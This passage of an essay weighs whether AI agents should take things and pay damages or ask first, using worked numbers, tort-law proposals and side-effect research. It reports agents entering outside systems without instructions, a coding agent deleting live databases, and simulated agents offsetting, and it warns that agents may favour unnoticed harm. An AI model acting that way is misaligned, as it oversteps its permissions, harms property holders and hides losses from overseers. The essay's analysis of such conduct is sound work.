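### One place in a fitness class

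Suppose a place in a full fitness class is worth $12 to an agent's user. Half the people with places would sell for $6, and the other half would want $20. The agent can't tell them apart, and the official damages are $10.

If the agent takes a place and pays, its user gains $2. A holder who would have sold for $6 gains $4, and one who wanted $20 loses $10, so holders lose $3 on average. Each taking therefore destroys an average of $1 of value. If the agent asks first, only the $6 holders sell. That creates $6 of value half the time, or $3 on average, less the cost of asking. Asking is better than doing nothing if it costs less than $3. If it costs more, the agent should leave the class alone.

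An agent that cares only about its user's money would still take the place. Taking earns the user $2 every time. If buyer and seller split the gain equally, at a price of $9, asking earns only $1.50 on average, even when asking is free. Damages of $13, the true average loss, would make taking unprofitable, so the user could gain only if the agent asked.

Taking and paying does better when the place is worth more to the user:

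| Value to the user | Average total gain from taking and paying | Average total gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | −$1 | $3, less the cost of asking | Ask if it costs under $3, otherwise do nothing |
| $16 | +$3 | $5, less the cost of asking | Ask if it costs under $2, otherwise take and pay |
| $25 | +$12 | At most $12, less the cost of asking | Take and pay |

The last row resembles an emergency. The place is worth more to the user than to any holder, so asking can only add expense or lead to a failed bargain. But with damages of $10, holders lose $3 on average in every row.

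### Prices the agent can influence

In the fitness class the agent knew the damages in advance. Usually it would have to estimate them, and if it picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate tends to be too low. Suppose an agent has ten plans that would each do $100 of harm, and its estimates are right on average but can be anywhere from $80 to $120. It will choose the plan with the lowest estimate, which will average about $84. Takers who pick whatever the court has underpriced create the same problem, but the agent needn't be trying to exploit anyone. If it pays its own estimate, holders lose about $16 on average, so somebody else should set the final price.

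An agent trained to keep costs down may also learn to favour harm that nobody notices. A court could award extra damages for the losses that are discovered, but only if it knew how many were not, and the agent's own records might be the only evidence of those.

Some takings do no measurable harm. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had entered outside companies' systems without instructions, though with no reported damage (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). Compensation for measurable harm in such cases could be as small as the Jacques' $1.

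Small losses also add up. If a million copies of an agent each cause a one-cent loss ten times a day, the total is $100,000 a day, yet no single loss is worth claiming. The harm can grow faster than the number of agents. A supermarket may hardly notice one bus in its car park, but 50 would leave its customers nowhere to park. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may all underprice the same kind of harm, and an insurer could receive all the claims at once. Human drivers misjudge different things, so some of their errors cancel out.

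Compensation also depends on courts that the agent can't sway. An agent could produce more legal argument than a claimant could afford to answer, as Chicago outspent the owners of cheap land. A company with thousands of agents could use them to lobby for lower official prices. An AI that controlled the courts could take things and pay nothing. A duty to ask also needs courts, but not to restrain an agent that reliably stops when a holder refuses.

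### Losses beyond anyone's means

Shavell calls injurers *judgment-proof* if they can't pay all the damages they owe. Suppose an agent's owner has $30,000, and the agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A safer set-up costing $2,000 would halve the chance. The set-up is worth buying because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability the owner can lose only $30,000, so the set-up saves the owner just $1,500 in expected damages, and the owner won't buy it.

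A negligence rule works better here. If buying the set-up counts as reasonable care, it frees the owner from liability altogether, which is worth $3,000. But the victims of the remaining accidents get nothing.

Such an owner also has little reason to buy full insurance, because $70,000 of the $100,000 cover would pay for losses the owner would never have borne. The law can require insurance. Shavell shows that this leads to proper care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make customers less careful. AI agents may be easier to check than drivers, since an insurer could ask for the agents' logs and settings.

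A large compulsory bond would exclude too many people. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage, but is so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could pay for the expected loss and might run the plant with reasonable care. Likewise, if a bond had to cover the most damage an AI agent could do, only the richest users could use agents.

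Some losses are irreversible, however rich the payer is. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent deleted live databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. If a company has a copy of the deleted data, its loss is mainly the cost of the interruption and of restoring the data, but without a copy, no payment can bring the data back.

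Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is $1 million.

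Weil proposes collecting the difference earlier, through punitive damages for smaller harms that arise from the same danger. If the system has a one-in-100 chance of causing one of these smaller harms, a penalty of $9.9 billion would add the missing $99 million to the company's expected payment. If the chance is one in 1,000, the penalty would have to be $99 billion, far more than the company could pay.

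In the discussion under his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme wouldn't work well if companies expected few near misses. Companies might also prevent near misses without reducing the danger behind them, so he would base the penalty on how closely the near misses are linked to that danger. American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. He also suggests requiring companies to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that a company would have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or releasing it.

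### Agents that undo the wrong thing

Compensation is meant to undo the effect of a taking on the holder. Research on simple agents suggests that training an AI to undo its effects can go wrong. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded simulated agents for completing a task and penalized them for changing their surroundings. They measured the change against a baseline, which was how the surroundings would have been if the agent had done nothing.

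In one test, a vase was moving along a conveyor belt and would break at the end. The agent earned its reward by taking the vase off the belt, then put it back on to break. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as a change, and the agent was penalized until it restored that outcome. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *offsetting*.

An agent that must leave holders as well off as before could make a similar mistake. If it blocked a shop's entrance for an hour, it might repaint the door, value the work at $50 and record the debt as paid, even though the owner liked the old colour. Paying in money avoids this problem because the owner can choose how to spend it.

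Krakovna and colleagues solved the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of doing nothing from the start, so putting the vase back no longer reduces the penalty. But some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of an agent that closes a door it opened earlier. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that the step-by-step comparison removes every incentive for offsetting, whether good or bad, and calls offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

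The same fix would remove a compensating agent's incentive to repair the harm it had done. The experiments used tiny simulated worlds and agents much simpler than today's, so we can't infer from them how often either mistake would occur in practice.

### Asking by default, with narrow exceptions

A mixed design would require agents to ask first except in an emergency or when the harm is trivial. In those cases, the agent could act and compensate afterward, as in the rule for the ship in the storm. The exceptions need to be defined so that an agent can't easily stretch them.

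In the burst-pipe case, the agent would first ring the bakery. If nobody answered, it would close the valve, leave the baker a message and restore the water as soon as a plumber had isolated the leak. If the bakery lost $400 of bread and the flood would have done $30,000 of damage, the building's owner might pay the baker $500. The extra $100 would be meant to discourage agents from declaring emergencies too readily. Someone other than the agent would later check whether the emergency was real.

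The exception for trivial harm would apply only if the effect was small and reversible. It would also need a limit on total harm, or a company could divide a large taking among many agents. For example, all of one company's drones together might impose up to $1 of noise a year on each household, which allows 1,000 flights at a tenth of a cent each. Beyond that, the company would have to negotiate with the town. Payment would be automatic, and an agent would avoid anyone who refused if it could do so easily, as a drone can usually fly around one house.

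Agents that ask can provide evidence on whether to widen these exceptions. Before each request, an agent could record the price it expected the holder to want, and researchers could compare this with the holder's answer. Holders may exaggerate, so for a random sample of requests the researchers could draw the price by chance, as Kahneman and his colleagues did with the mugs. If the estimates were accurate and very few holders refused at any price, there would be a case for letting agents take and pay for that kind of thing, though results for parking spaces would be weak evidence about private files.

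Researchers would also need to test the compensation process. They could let agents cause small planned losses to volunteers and count how many the agents reported and paid for in full. After any change, they should check whether takings had risen sharply, as late pick-ups did when day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine. Even good results would not justify an exception for catastrophic harm, because a record of paying small claims doesn't show that anyone could pay a very large one.
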